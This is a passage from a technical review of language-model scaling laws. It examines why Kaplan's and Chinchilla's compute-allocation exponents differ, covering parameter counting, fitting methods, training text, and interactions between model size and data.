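| 1 million | 83% | 0.96 |
| 10 million | 51% | 0.85 |
| 100 million | 18% | 0.61 |
| 1 billion | 5% | 0.54 |
| Unlimited | 0% | 0.51 |

As an example, compare models with 1 million and 1 billion non-embedding parameters. Their totals are 5.7 million and 1.05 billion, so N grows 1,000 times but T only 182 times. The constants behind the table give these results under the two ways of counting:

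| | Without embeddings | With embeddings |
|---|---|---|
| Best data for the small model | 1.5 billion tokens | 170 million tokens |
| Best data for the large model | 26 billion tokens | 24 billion tokens |
| Growth in compute | 17,000 times | 26,000 times |
| Growth in model size | 1,000 times | 182 times |
| Allocation exponent | 0.71 | 0.51 |

Leaving out the embeddings hardly changes the advice for the large model, but it makes the small model appear to need about nine times as much data, because the count then omits most of the small model's compute.

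To imitate Kaplan's study more closely, Pearce and Song fitted a single power law to the best model size for each amount of compute in their artificial training curves, which they also used for the exponent of loss against compute. The exponent for model size was 0.74 with Chinchilla's original constants and 0.78 with the corrected ones, close to Kaplan's 0.73.

They also trained five real models, ranging from 0.8 to 4.6 million total parameters. The runs gave an exponent of 0.49 counting embedding parameters and 0.74 excluding them. The match is striking, but five models covering less than a sixfold range of sizes are a weak basis for an exponent, and these models had a context length of only 16 tokens. The calculation's weakness is that it extends Chinchilla's law to very small models.

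### How the two explanations fit together

Both studies correct the parameter count by adding the same number of parameters, the vocabulary size times the model's width. Pearce and Song get this number by including the embedding table, and Porian and colleagues by including the last layer. Pearce and Song find that the way parameters were counted, together with the small scale of the experiments, is enough to explain the published gap, and they treat differences in training as secondary. But in Porian and colleagues' experiments, correcting the count lowers the exponent by 0.13, correcting the warm-up lowers it by another 0.10, and tuning lowers it by about 0.10 more.

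The counting explanation alone can explain the exponent of 0.73, but not the 0.88 that Kaplan and colleagues measured before correcting for batch size. Porian and colleagues reproduce both values, and they trained at budgets about a thousand times larger than Pearce and Song's. Their explanation is therefore more complete, although it requires three corrections instead of one.

The two sets of results are easier to reconcile if the effects of the counting error and the long warm-up overlap. Pearce and Song's formula gives an average exponent of about 0.74 from the counting error alone over Porian and colleagues' range of budgets. Porian and colleagues got 0.717 with both the counting error and the long warm-up, so the warm-up seems to add little when the counting error is already present.

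The example above suggests a reason. The best run for the small model uses 1.5 billion tokens under Kaplan's way of counting, about as many as Kaplan's warm-up. The correct count reduces this to 170 million, which makes the warm-up about nine times as long as the whole run. The long warm-up would then distort the result mostly after the count is corrected, and Porian and colleagues measured its effect at that point. Their tuned experiment cannot confirm this because they restored both errors at once.

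Nobody outside the original team can check either explanation against Kaplan's own runs, because the raw data is not public. *Practical Scaling Laws* (2026) notes this and instead uses 238 loss measurements from Porian and colleagues' Kaplan-style runs.

### Later tests

In Barkeshli and colleagues' experiments with two-layer transformers, leaving embeddings out of the parameter count was enough to produce the gap between Kaplan's and Chinchilla's allocations, without any change to the learning-rate schedule. With embeddings included, the exponents for model size and data were nearly equal. Without them, the exponent for model size was 0.742, but the exponent for data was 0.386, well above Kaplan's 0.27. These two exponents add up to 1.13, when they should add up to about 1.

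Two-layer models are also an extreme case, since even at the study's largest width, 2,048, a 50,000-token embedding table is about as large as the rest of the model. Barkeshli and colleagues suggest that the schedule and other training choices may matter more for deeper models. In their other experiments, which used a different training setup, the exponent for model size was only about 0.42. The training setup can therefore move the exponent below Chinchilla's as well as above it.

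Saunders, Ren and He (2026), in *Compute-Optimal Scaling Laws for Spiking Language Models*, found a similar effect in networks whose neurons send all-or-nothing pulses. Their models have separate matrices for input and output tokens. The same runs gave an exponent of 0.748 when the parameter count included neither matrix, 0.624 when it included only the output matrix, and 0.556 when it included both.

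Saunders and colleagues prefer to count both the input and output matrices, and conclude that most of the difference from Chinchilla's 0.50 comes from counting. But the input matrix takes almost no compute, so counting only the output matrix, as Porian and colleagues do, estimates training compute better. That count leaves a sizeable difference. The estimates are also uncertain because they come from only four compute budgets. Leaving out one budget at a time gave preferred exponents from 0.53 to 0.62.

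Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling*, deliberately altered the parameter counts in Chinchilla's data and refitted the law. Multiplying every count by the same number left the allocation exponent almost unchanged, because it altered small and large models in the same proportion. Adding or subtracting a fixed number did change the exponent. The fitted α rose from 0.20 with about 40 million parameters subtracted to 0.48 with about 40 million added, while β showed no clear trend. With β at about 0.37, the allocation exponent falls from 0.65 to 0.43.

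Subtracting a fixed number of parameters from each model's count moves the exponent towards Kaplan's. This resembles leaving out the embeddings, because both remove a larger share of a small model. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that Chinchilla's published parameter counts differ by up to 15% from those implied by its model dimensions. The discrepancy did not meaningfully change the fitted law or the advice of about 20 tokens per parameter.

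### What the gap says about the formulas

None of these corrections changes the formula for loss. Pearce and Song get both exponents from Chinchilla's additive law by changing which parameters they count and the range of model sizes. Porian and colleagues bring the exponent from 0.835 to 0.497 without fitting a formula for loss in terms of N and D. Kaplan's 0.73 came from measurements of the best model size at each level of compute, not from the coupled formula for L(N, D). The disagreement over allocation is therefore not evidence for either the additive or the coupled law.

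Poor training settings could still distort a comparison of formulas. Videau and colleagues warn that badly tuned runs might hide some of the interaction between model size and data and shift the best number of tokens per parameter, so they adjusted the batch size and learning rate for each run.

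## How the method of estimation changes the exponents

Hoffmann and colleagues estimated Chinchilla's allocation exponent in three ways and got 0.50, 0.49 and 0.46. The lowest value came from an optimiser that stopped too early, and correcting this raises it to about 0.51. Other estimation errors mostly change the recommended amount of data for a given compute budget and affect the exponent less. None of these errors is nearly large enough to explain the gap between Chinchilla's exponent and Kaplan's 0.73.

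### Chinchilla's three approaches

The envelope method uses whole training curves. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of 70 million to 10 billion parameters, four times at each size, with planned lengths that varied by a factor of 16. They smoothed and interpolated the curves to get a loss for every amount of compute along each run. At each of 1,500 levels of compute, they found the run with the lowest loss and recorded its model size and the number of tokens it had processed. These points form the lower envelope of the curves, and a power law fitted to them gave an exponent of 0.50 for model size. Every point on the envelope came from the last 15% of a run, when the learning rate had almost finished decaying.

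The parabola method uses only the loss at the end of each run. Hoffmann and colleagues trained models of many sizes, up to 16 billion parameters, at each of nine compute budgets from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ operations. They fitted a parabola to each budget's isoFLOP curve, with model size on a logarithmic scale, and took its lowest point as the best size. A power law relating the nine best sizes to compute had an exponent of 0.49.

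The formula fit uses the final losses from both sets of runs to estimate all five constants of Chinchilla's law at once. The allocation exponent is then β/(α + β), which gave 0.46.

Small differences between these exponents lead to different advice for large models. The table gives each method's estimate of the best number of tokens per parameter, calculated from the projections in the Chinchilla paper.

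| Model size | Envelope | Parabolas | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion | 20.2 | 20.0 | 27.1 |
| 10 billion | 20.5 | 22.0 | 41.0 |
| 10 trillion | 21.6 | 29.2 | 142.6 |

### Fitting the formula with a Huber loss

To fit the formula, Hoffmann and colleagues needed a measure of how badly a set of constants matches the runs. For each run they took the residual z, the difference between the logarithms of the predicted and actual losses. A residual of 0.01 means that the prediction is off by about 1%. They then applied the Huber loss, which grows with the square of small residuals but only in proportion to large ones:

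Huber(z) = z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) otherwise

With squared errors, a run that is 10% off counts 100 times as much as a run that is 1% off, so a few failed runs can distort the whole fit. Hoffmann and colleagues set the threshold δ to 0.001, which reduces that ratio to about 10. Ordinary variation between runs usually exceeds this threshold, which is 0.0025 nats for a loss of 2.5, so the fit comes close to minimising the sum of absolute errors. Hoffmann and colleagues found that with a larger δ, the formula matched the small runs too closely and predicted larger ones poorly.

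No equation gives the best constants directly, so Hoffmann and colleagues used L-BFGS, an algorithm that starts from a guess and repeatedly adjusts the constants to lower the total error. It can stop at a local minimum, where the constants fit better than any nearby values but are not the best overall. They therefore ran it from a grid of 4,500 starting points and kept the best result.

*Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* notes that its formula recommended smaller models than its other two methods did, and attributes this to the Huber loss. The formula fit the low-compute runs less well, so the Huber loss gave them less influence. The higher-compute runs then dominated the fit, and at high compute the best model size seemed to grow more slowly. This explanation was reasonable, but most of the discrepancy had a simpler cause.

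### An optimiser that stopped too early

Besiroglu and colleagues, at the research group Epoch AI, found the cause in *Chinchilla Scaling*. They did not have the original data, so they took data from a scatter plot in the Chinchilla paper, where each point's position gives a run's model size and compute and its colour gives the loss. They converted the plot to a format that stores each point's coordinates and colour as text, then matched the colours to the plot's colour scale. This recovered 245 of the more than 400 runs. The scale has only 256 colours, so the recovered losses are accurate to about 0.01 nats.

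They fitted the same formula with the same Huber loss. The main fit leaves out five outliers, which are runs with fewer than 0.4 tokens per parameter and unusually high losses. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the constants.

| | Original, unrounded | Refit | Standard error of refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.693 | 1.817 | 0.03 |
| A | 406 | 482 | 125 |
| α | 0.339 | 0.348 | 0.02 |
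| B | 411 | 2,085 | 1,293 |
| β | 0.285 | 0.366 | 0.02 |
| Allocation exponent | 0.456 | 0.513 | 0.02 |
| Best size at Gopher's budget | 40 billion | 72 billion | – |
| Tokens per parameter at that size | 59 | 18 | – |

The refit's optimal allocation almost exactly matches the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built, with 70 billion parameters and 20 tokens per parameter. The 80% interval for its allocation exponent, about 0.49 to 0.54, overlaps the intervals for the envelope (0.488 to 0.502) and the parabolas (0.462 to 0.534), so the three methods no longer conflict.

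Only E and β changed by more than chance would explain. These changes can offset each other, because a higher E leaves less loss for the data term to account for. For a model of unlimited size trained on 10 billion tokens, the original and refitted constants give losses that differ by less than 0.001 nats. At a trillion tokens, which is beyond the range of the runs, the original constants give 1.85 nats and the refitted constants give 1.90.

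Hoffmann and colleagues refitted the formula to random subsets of the runs and reported an interval of 0.454 to 0.455 for its allocation exponent, which was narrow enough to be a warning sign. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times wider. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of runs, so an interval as narrow as the published one would have required roughly 600,000 runs, about 2,500 times as many as Besiroglu and colleagues had.

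Both problems arose because Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of adding them up. Averaging does not move the minimum, but it makes every slope hundreds of times smaller. The optimiser stops when its progress falls below a set threshold, so it stopped before reaching the best constants. In the refits to random subsets, it hardly moved from its starting point, so every subset gave nearly the same answer. The original team agreed with this diagnosis, and one of its lead authors, Sebastian Borgeaud, explained the mistake publicly.

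Rounding the constants was a separate problem. Besiroglu and colleagues used log-likelihood (higher is better) to measure how well each set of constants fits the recovered data. The rounded constants scored 562, the unrounded ones 838 and the refit 880. Rounding therefore caused most of the poor fit, but the early stop had a larger effect on the advice, because rounding barely changed the allocation exponent.

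### Five runs that change the answer

The agreement at 0.51 depends on leaving out the five outliers. Besiroglu and colleagues repeated the fit with them included and concluded that their main findings still held. Their appendix gives the allocation exponent as 0.512 for this fit too, but the exponents printed beside it, α = 0.345 and β = 0.452, give 0.567. With those constants, the optimal model at Gopher's budget has about 123 billion parameters and is trained on about 6 tokens per parameter.

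Leaving these runs out is reasonable, because their losses were up to 70% higher than other models' with similar compute, nobody has explained why, and a ratio below 0.4 is far from any that a laboratory would choose. Still, leaving out this 2% of the runs changes the exponent by about as much as the optimiser's error did, even with a Huber loss, which is designed to limit the influence of outliers.

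The uncertainty also grows as the fit is extrapolated further beyond the data. Even after excluding the outliers, Besiroglu and colleagues found that their fit was consistent with anything from 4 to 40 tokens per parameter for compute budgets of 10²⁶ operations or more.

### Why a parabola misses the minimum

The parabola method avoids L-BFGS, and laboratories including Meta and DeepSeek have adopted it. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (Czech, Xu and colleagues, 2026) showed that the method gives slightly wrong answers even when the data contain no noise and follow Chinchilla's law exactly.

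The reason is that an isoFLOP curve is not a parabola. Let w be the natural logarithm of a model's size divided by the best size, so that w = 0 at the minimum. With compute fixed, a larger model trains on proportionally less data, and Chinchilla's formula becomes

L = E + P e^(−αw) + Q e^(βw)

P and Q are the size and data terms at the best split, where αP = βQ. The third derivative of L at the minimum measures how lopsided the curve is:

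β³Q − α³P = αP(β² − α²)

The loss curve is symmetric around its minimum only if α and β are equal. If α is larger, the loss rises more steeply for models that are too small than for models that are too large. A parabola is symmetric, so the minimum of the best-fitting one is shifted towards larger models, and the estimate of the best model size is too large.

If the model sizes are spread evenly from 1/r to r times the best size, we calculate that the lowest point moves by roughly (α − β)(ln r)²/10 on the scale of w. Using Chinchilla's rounded exponents, Czech and colleagues report that the error in the fitted law's intercept rises from 0.3% when the sizes extend to a factor of 2 either side of the best to 4.1% when they extend to a factor of 16. The 4.1% is a percentage of the intercept's logarithm and corresponds to recommending 5.1% too few tokens.

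The shift multiplies the estimate of the best model size by the same factor at every compute budget. This changes the coefficient of the allocation law but not its exponent, so the shift cannot explain any difference between 0.49 and the other estimates.

### Off-centre experiments

Researchers do not know the best model size before an experiment, so they rarely centre the tested sizes on it. A parabola fitted to one side of the curve also misplaces the minimum, even if α and β are equal. If the tested range is off by the same factor at every budget, the exponent is again unaffected. But if the range drifts away from the best size as budgets grow, the error grows too and changes the exponent.

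A narrow range makes this problem worse because fewer models lie near the true minimum, but a wide range increases the error from unequal exponents, so no single width avoids both.

Drift alone changes the exponent only slightly in a clean example. If α and β are both 0.31, and the centre of a narrow range drifts from the best size at 10¹⁷ operations to three times the best number of tokens at 10²¹, the exponent for model size comes out about 0.004 too low by our own arithmetic. The errors are larger when the exponents are very unequal. Czech and colleagues found that with α three times β, the same drift could throw off the recommended number of tokens by up to 35% at 10²⁴ operations.

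Their main practical example is Llama 3, Meta's family of open models, the largest of which has 405 billion parameters. They recovered the isoFLOP data from the published plot and reproduced Meta's exponent for data, 0.537. At the largest model's budget of 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations, the parabolas gave a recommended token count about 60% higher than a direct fit of Chinchilla's formula to the same data.

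Czech and colleagues, using the same kind of calculation as Gundlach and colleagues, estimate that a 60% error in the amount of data wastes 6.5% of the compute budget, or about $1.4 million at their assumed prices, with a 90% interval from $0.4 million to $2.9 million. The waste is small because the loss changes slowly near the best split between model size and data.

The simulated errors do not fully explain this result. In artificial data generated from the Llama 3 formula, a drift of up to a factor of three caused only 0.2% waste, so the real data must have had larger problems. Removing points far to one side of a curve's minimum, and whole budgets at which the curve was nearly flat, eliminated almost all of the waste.

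They applied the same cleaning to Chinchilla's recovered data, and at about Gopher's budget the waste fell from 37.9% to 12.5%. This is good evidence that the choice of points matters, but weaker evidence about the size of the error, because the waste is measured against a formula that was itself fitted. Czech and colleagues list allocation exponents of 0.557 to 0.567 for fits to 217 of the Chinchilla runs. These are close to what Besiroglu and colleagues found with the outliers included, and well above the 0.51 from Besiroglu and colleagues' main fit.

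### Searching over two constants instead of five

Czech and colleagues recommend fitting the whole formula, but with an easier search called variable projection. Once α and β are fixed, N^−α and D^−β are just known numbers for each run, and the formula is a weighted sum of them:

L = E + A × N^−α + B × D^−β

For any given α and β, ordinary least squares gives the best E, A and B directly, so the computer only has to search over α and β. It starts with a coarse grid and refines the best point.

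This helps because the five-constant search is badly conditioned: the error changes steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. In one of their examples, the curvature of the error was about 350 billion times as large in the steepest direction as in the flattest. The flattest directions corresponded almost entirely to A and B, so an optimiser can make good progress on the exponents and stop before it has settled A and B. When the search covered only α and β, the ratio fell to about 11.

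In a deliberately difficult test with noise and drifting ranges, the largest error in the exponent for model size was 716% with parabolas, 44% with Chinchilla's formula fit and 34% with variable projection. The formula fit and variable projection had similar typical errors. Even when Czech and colleagues removed every source of bias, the parabolas' estimates had about eight times the variance of those from the other methods.

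Variable projection relies on squared errors in the loss itself, so it does not directly apply to the usual Huber loss on logarithms, as Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026) point out in *Ambiguous Fits*. They also report, as an informal observation, that fitting logarithms gives better predictions at larger scales. For the 217 Chinchilla runs, the choice changes the exponent only slightly, from 0.567 with squared errors in the loss to 0.557 with squared errors in its logarithm.

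### Good fits that disagree

Besiroglu and colleagues corrected one optimisation error, but it was still unknown how close the standard procedure usually gets to the best fit. Mlodozeniec and Frei answered this question with an algorithm that guarantees its result. It divides the possible values of the constants into boxes and calculates the lowest error that any point in each box could have. If this lowest error is higher than the error of a fit it has already found, it discards the box. Otherwise it splits the box and repeats.

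Mlodozeniec and Frei tested the standard procedure on four sets of runs, including the recovered Chinchilla data. With 3,125 starting points, its error was 2% to 180% above the minimum. Some of this excess may come from the same mistake as before, because they also average the error over runs and use the optimiser's default settings.

Some ambiguity would remain even with a perfect optimiser. In an artificial example with one input variable, two fits had errors within 1% of the minimum, but when they were extended to 300 times the range of the data, their estimates of the compute needed to reach a given loss differed by a factor of 75. For the four real sets of runs, the factor was between 14 and 146 among fits at least as good as the standard one. These figures describe forecasts of loss at 20 tokens per parameter, not the allocation exponent, but they are a reason to distrust any single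 set of constants far outside the data used to fit it.

### How much of the disagreement estimation explains

Kaplan and colleagues had an easier fitting problem because they could fit a straight line on logarithmic axes without an elaborate search for its constants. They got their exponent of 0.73 from a procedure much like Chinchilla's envelope method, not from their formula for L(N, D).

Droppo and Elibol fitted their formula in stages. They fitted one curve to five models trained on different amounts of data and another to five models of different sizes, with the same floor in both. They then kept those constants and added the outer exponent to describe 21 models. They report no fitting criterion, optimiser or error bars, so it is unclear how much the constants might change in a joint fit. Joint fits also have problems. Kricheli and colleagues show that the size and data terms become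 hard to separate if every run has the same number of tokens per parameter.

For Chinchilla, the estimates discussed above are:

| Method | Allocation exponent |
|---|---|
| Formula, original fit | 0.46 |
| Parabolas | 0.49 |
| Envelope | 0.50 |
| Formula, refit without the outliers | 0.51 |
| Formula, variable projection on 217 runs | 0.57 |
| Formula, refit with the outliers | 0.57 |

Correcting the optimiser accounts for about 0.05 of the spread in the exponent. The rest depends more on which runs go into the fit than on the fitting method. The highest estimate, 0.57, is still 0.16 below Kaplan's 0.73.

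Exponents also differ widely when the method of estimation stays the same. Using the envelope method, Kaplan got 0.73 and Chinchilla got 0.50. Porian and colleagues used isoFLOP curves throughout, and their exponent fell from 0.835 to 0.497 when they changed how they counted compute and trained the models. The method of estimation can therefore explain a few hundredths in Chinchilla's exponent, but very little of the gap between it and Kaplan's.

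## How the training text changes the exponents

Kaplan and colleagues trained only on web pages, while Hoffmann and colleagues used a broader mixture of text. To isolate the effect of the text, researchers have to change it while keeping the training recipe and estimation method the same. In two studies that did this, the allocation exponent changed by at most 0.04. Other studies found larger changes, but in conflicting directions, and some of their fits are unstable.

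### Text like Kaplan's and text like Chinchilla's

Porian and colleagues ran their experiments on two collections of text. OpenWebText2 has about 30 billion tokens from Reddit and resembles Kaplan's WebText2. RefinedWeb has about 600 billion tokens from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and resembles the web pages that made up about half of Chinchilla's training text.

The corrections to Kaplan's setup lowered the exponent from 0.864 to 0.518 on OpenWebText2 and from 0.835 to 0.497 on RefinedWeb. At every step, the two datasets gave exponents within 0.03 of each other, and the final 95% intervals overlap. The final difference of 0.02 may not come from the text alone, because Porian and colleagues tuned the settings only on RefinedWeb.

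Hoffmann and colleagues had made a similar check in an appendix, repeating their parabola method with the same tokenizer on C4, a cleaned collection of web pages, and on program code from GitHub. The exponent was 0.50 on C4 and 0.53 on GitHub, compared with 0.49 on their full mixture. They concluded that their result does not depend on the dataset as long as training does not go through it more than once.

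These extra fits are less precise because each used only four compute budgets, compared with nine for the full mixture. The 80% interval for the full mixture, 0.462 to 0.534, includes both new values. The difference between 0.50 and 0.53 also has little practical effect. If compute grows a thousandfold, the higher exponent gives a model about 23% larger.

### Does better text favour larger models?

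DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, found larger differences. Czech and colleagues list its exponents as 0.450 for an early version of DeepSeek's own training text, 0.524 for a later version and 0.578 for OpenWebText2, all from the parabola method. With a thousand times more compute, the best model would be 22 times larger under the lowest exponent and 54 times larger under the highest.

If the later version is better than the early one, and OpenWebText2 is better than both, better text favours larger models. But three collections would fall in the expected order by chance one time in six, so this is weak evidence for a general rule.

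According to *How Text Quality Interventions Reshape Neural Scaling Laws for LLMs* (Ardalani, Kang and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek's researchers suggested that differences in text might have contributed to the disagreement between Kaplan and Chinchilla. DeepSeek's exponent on OpenWebText2 limits how much the text can explain, because it is 0.15 below Kaplan's 0.73 on similar text. It is also 0.06 above the tuned exponent that Porian and colleagues found on the same collection, and that gap is about as large as the one between DeepSeek's exponents on OpenWebText2 and on its later text.

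Ardalani and colleagues studied the effect of text quality directly. They made 23 datasets from Common Crawl by filtering pages, removing duplicates or having a language model rewrite the text. They then trained over 2,000 models with the same architecture and recipe, and fitted Chinchilla's formula to the results for each dataset.

The first filter in the sequence uses perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts the text. The second removes pages with offensive content, and the third removes pages with unwanted patterns such as placeholder text and stray code. Ardalani and colleagues made further datasets from the filtered text, for example by removing exact duplicates or by keeping only pages with a high PageRank, a score based on links from other pages.

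The table gives the allocation exponents from the paper's main analysis, and those we calculate from a second set of constants in its appendix.

| Text | Exponent, main analysis | Exponent, appendix constants | Fitted floor, main analysis |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the perplexity filter | 0.477 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| Offensive pages also removed | 0.299 | 0.31 | 0.16 |
| Unwanted patterns also removed | 0.318 | 0.32 | 0.50 |
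| Then only high PageRank | 0.336 | 0.34 | 0.36 |
| Or then exact duplicates removed | 0.309 | 0.37 | 0.05 |

In this study, more filtering favours smaller models trained on more text, the opposite of DeepSeek's results. Nearly all of the change comes from removing offensive pages, and the later filters make little difference. Rewriting the text has a similar effect. We calculate from the published constants that the exponent is about 0.46 for ordinary web text and 0.38 for text that a language model has turned entirely into questions and answers.

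When Ardalani and colleagues extrapolated their fits to the compute budget of Llama 3.1's largest model, the predicted best number of tokens per parameter differed by a factor of up to 182 between the filtered datasets. The filtering experiments used models of up to 8 billion parameters and up to 40 billion tokens, so the Llama budget is at least 20,000 times that of any run in the fit.

These results also do not help explain Kaplan's high exponent, because filtering lowered the exponent here and Kaplan's text was already filtered by Reddit users' votes.

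### How reliable the filtering results are

The fitted floors are implausibly low for web text. Even if the highest one, 0.50 nats, were correct, a perfect model would typically give the right token a probability of about 61%. The experiments on rewritten text, which used up to 200 billion tokens, gave a floor of about 1.4 nats for ordinary web text. A poor estimate of the floor can also distort the exponents.

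Ardalani and colleagues paired each of the 23 training sets with 13 test sets. The standard fit gave a loss floor below 0.1 nats in 59% of the 299 pairs. The share was 82% among pairs with fewer than 30 runs and 26% among those with more than 45. Kricheli and colleagues studied five collections of text and likewise found that the choice of runs affects how well a fitted law predicts.

To stabilise the fits, Ardalani and colleagues added a penalty that pulls the floor towards a target:

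target floor = 0.05 × (H + K) × ln 2

H is the entropy of the test set's token frequencies in bits, and K measures how far those frequencies differ from the training set's. The penalty cut the share of floors below 0.1 nats to 3.3%. The differences between filters remained, and Ardalani and colleagues concluded that these differences reflect real effects of the text.

The differences persist, which is good evidence that they do not come only from floors close to zero. But the target is low. The factor of 0.05 has no theoretical basis, and Ardalani and colleagues chose it to match the range of observed losses. H cannot exceed 17 bits for their vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens, so it adds at most 0.59 nats to the target. The check therefore does not show that the differences would persist with a floor of 1.4 nats.

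The training recipe also makes the individual exponents less reliable. Every model used the same peak learning rate and a batch of about a million tokens, so the shortest runs, on 100 million tokens, had only about 100 updates. Porian and colleagues found that fixed settings of this kind distort the allocation exponent. The recipe was the same for every dataset, so it is unlikely to have produced all of the differences between their exponents.

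The exponents also depend on the test text. Ardalani and colleagues measured losses on web pages and on other sources such as books, legal documents and medical papers. When they ranked the filtered datasets by a fitted exponent, the rankings from different test sets agreed only moderately, with average correlations of 0.46 for the model-size exponent and 0.32 for the data exponent. For rewritten text, the correlations were 0.76 and 0.91. Each exponent from this study therefore describes a combination of training and test text, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues measured the loss on the training text.

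### Program code

Studies of code also disagree. Luo, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws for Code*, trained 117 models with 0.2 to 3.8 billion parameters on public code, and adjusted the learning rate and batch size for each run. Their fit of Chinchilla's formula was

L = 0.2193 + 534.374/N^0.4853 + 76.0743/D^0.2983

The best model size then grows as C^0.38 under the general allocation rule, compared with C^0.53 in Hoffmann and colleagues' fit to GitHub code. The best number of tokens per parameter rises from about 77 at 10²⁰ operations to about 200 at 5 × 10²¹.

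Luo and colleagues tested the higher ratio by training three more models at a budget of about 5 × 10²¹ operations:

| Tokens per parameter | Parameters | Tokens | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 6.37 billion | 127 billion | 0.2568 |
| 150 | 2.27 billion | 341 billion | 0.2538 |
| 424 | 1.34 billion | 567 billion | 0.2585 |

The model trained on 150 tokens per parameter had the lowest loss, about 1.2% below the model trained on 20. This result supports training code models on more data per parameter than Chinchilla's usual ratio. It is weaker evidence for the exponent of 0.38, because three runs at one budget cannot show how the best ratio changes with compute. Chinchilla's formula overestimated all three losses, by 1.7% to 3.5%, and most of these errors are larger than the differences between the models.

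Luo and colleagues attribute code's need for data to repetition, since a model learns the common patterns early and then needs much more code for new ones to appear. However, they took their comparison curves for ordinary language from earlier studies, so the curves differ in more than the text. The contrast with Hoffmann and colleagues' exponent of 0.53 has the same problem, because Hoffmann and colleagues used parabolas and a different tokenizer, while Luo and colleagues fitted the formula to losses on a company's internal code.

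Yang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in another paper called *Scaling Laws for Code*, compared seven programming languages with better controls. For each language, they trained models of ten sizes on six amounts of data, 420 runs in all, using the same architecture throughout. Python had the largest exponents for both model size and data, while Rust, which has stricter rules, had notably smaller ones. The best ratio of parameters to tokens also varied substantially between languages.

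Yang and colleagues conclude that a language with a high data exponent relative to its model-size exponent, such as Python, favours larger datasets. But the allocation rule implies the opposite trend, with more of each increase in compute going to the model. Python could still need more tokens per parameter at a particular budget, depending on the coefficients as well as the exponents.

### Why text might change an exponent

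Poor text could affect allocation without changing any exponent. Subramanyam, Chen and Grossman (2025), in *Scaling Laws Revisited*, add a measure of data quality to Chinchilla's formula, based partly on the idea that a noisy or repetitive dataset works like a smaller one. In the simplest version of this idea, only a fraction q of the tokens is useful, and the data term becomes

B/(qD)^β = (B q^−β)/D^β

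With the corrected Chinchilla constants, halving q changes the allocation coefficient but leaves the exponent at 0.51. At every compute budget, the best number of tokens rises by about 43% and the best model size falls by 30%, so the best number of tokens per parameter roughly doubles.

Ardalani and colleagues found that the exponents changed as well as the coefficients, which this simple version cannot produce. Token frequency may be one cause, since some theories link a scaling exponent to how steeply frequency falls from common tokens to rare ones. Across the filtered datasets, however, this steepness correlated at only −0.37 with the model-size exponent and hardly at all with the data exponent.

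By contrast, the theory of Cagnetta and colleagues correctly predicted the data exponent for two very different collections, TinyStories (simple children's stories) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). This is a reason to expect the exponent to depend somewhat on the text. But allocation depends on the ratio between the data exponent and the model-size exponent, and the theory predicts only the data exponent. If a change of text changed both exponents by the same proportion, the best model size and amount of data would still grow with compute at the same rates.

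### Why speech tells us little about text

Droppo and Elibol changed much more than the training text. Their models predicted sound measurements instead of probabilities for tokens. Each model had to produce ten sets of measurements, one of which was the set it had just received, so part of the loss measured how well the model copied its input.

Both the kind of data and the training task can change an allocation exponent. In one published study listed by Czech and colleagues, which covered models for text, images and video, the exponent was 0.47 for language and 0.37 for vision. In another study they list, on protein sequences, it was 0.58 for models that predicted the next element and 0.78 for models that filled in missing ones.

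The exponent of 0.55 implied by Droppo and Elibol's formula is therefore not evidence that language models should follow a similar rule. Droppo and Elibol expected their findings to apply to similar speech recordings. They also suggested adding controlled amounts of noise to the recordings to see how the irreducible loss changes. This would isolate the effect of data quality on speech models, which their comparison of model sizes and amounts of data could not do.

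## Whether model size and data interact

Doubling the training data lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models under Chinchilla's formula, but by more for large models under Kaplan's formula and Droppo and Elibol's. Recent measurements show an interaction of this kind, but its strength varies between sets of training runs, and it is weak in Chinchilla's data.

### Looking for an interaction without a formula

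The simplest test trains two model sizes on the same two amounts of data, which takes four runs. If the law is additive, the extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for both sizes, whatever form the size and data terms take. The irreducible loss cancels, so the test doesn't require an estimate of it. But the differences are small compared with the noise, so a reliable test needs many more runs.

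Li, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Predictable Scale*, trained about 1,000 models to map how loss depends on size and data. They compared runs of the same model size whose amounts of data differed by a factor of √2. The resulting drop in loss depended systematically on model size, which an additive law rules out. They built this dependence into a law called Farseer:

L(N, D) = U(N) + B(N)/D^A(N)

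U, B and A are each functions of model size with three constants. With the published constants, the data exponent A falls from about 0.42 for a model with 200 million parameters to 0.21 for one with 6.4 billion. The larger model can still gain more from extra data because its data term starts out larger. We calculate that going from 10 to 80 billion tokens lowers the loss by about 0.034 bits per character for the smaller model and 0.054 for the larger.

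Videau and colleagues used 404 Farseer runs to estimate the mixed derivative directly. Around each point, they fitted a polynomial in log N and log D to the nearest runs, giving the closest ones the most weight. The coefficient of the product of log N and log D measures the interaction near that point. The estimates were non-zero across the whole grid and mostly negative, so model size and data reinforce each other.

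The interaction is modest. In a simpler fit to the first derivatives, ten times as much data makes extra parameters about 35% more effective, and ten times as many parameters makes extra data about 17% more effective. An additive law predicts no change in either case.

The polynomials describe the logarithm of the loss, which has a negative mixed derivative even under an additive law, because the same reduction is a larger fraction of a lower loss. The estimates therefore need converting back to the loss. Videau and colleagues give the conversion for the first derivatives but not for the mixed one. Li and colleagues avoid the problem by working with differences in the loss itself, and they also found an interaction.

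### Adding one exponent to Chinchilla's formula

Videau and colleagues propose a law that they call Skaling:

L(N, D) = E + (A/N^α + B/D^β)^k

This is Chinchilla's formula with an outer exponent, k. Unlike Droppo and Elibol's formula, it keeps the floor, E, outside the bracket.

They fitted the law to the Farseer runs and to a grid of their own, with models of 134 million to 4.9 billion parameters and 316 million to 316 billion tokens. The fitted k was 0.41 to 0.45 on Farseer, depending on which runs they used, and 0.31 on their own grid. All these values are between Kaplan's value of about 0.1 and Chinchilla's 1.

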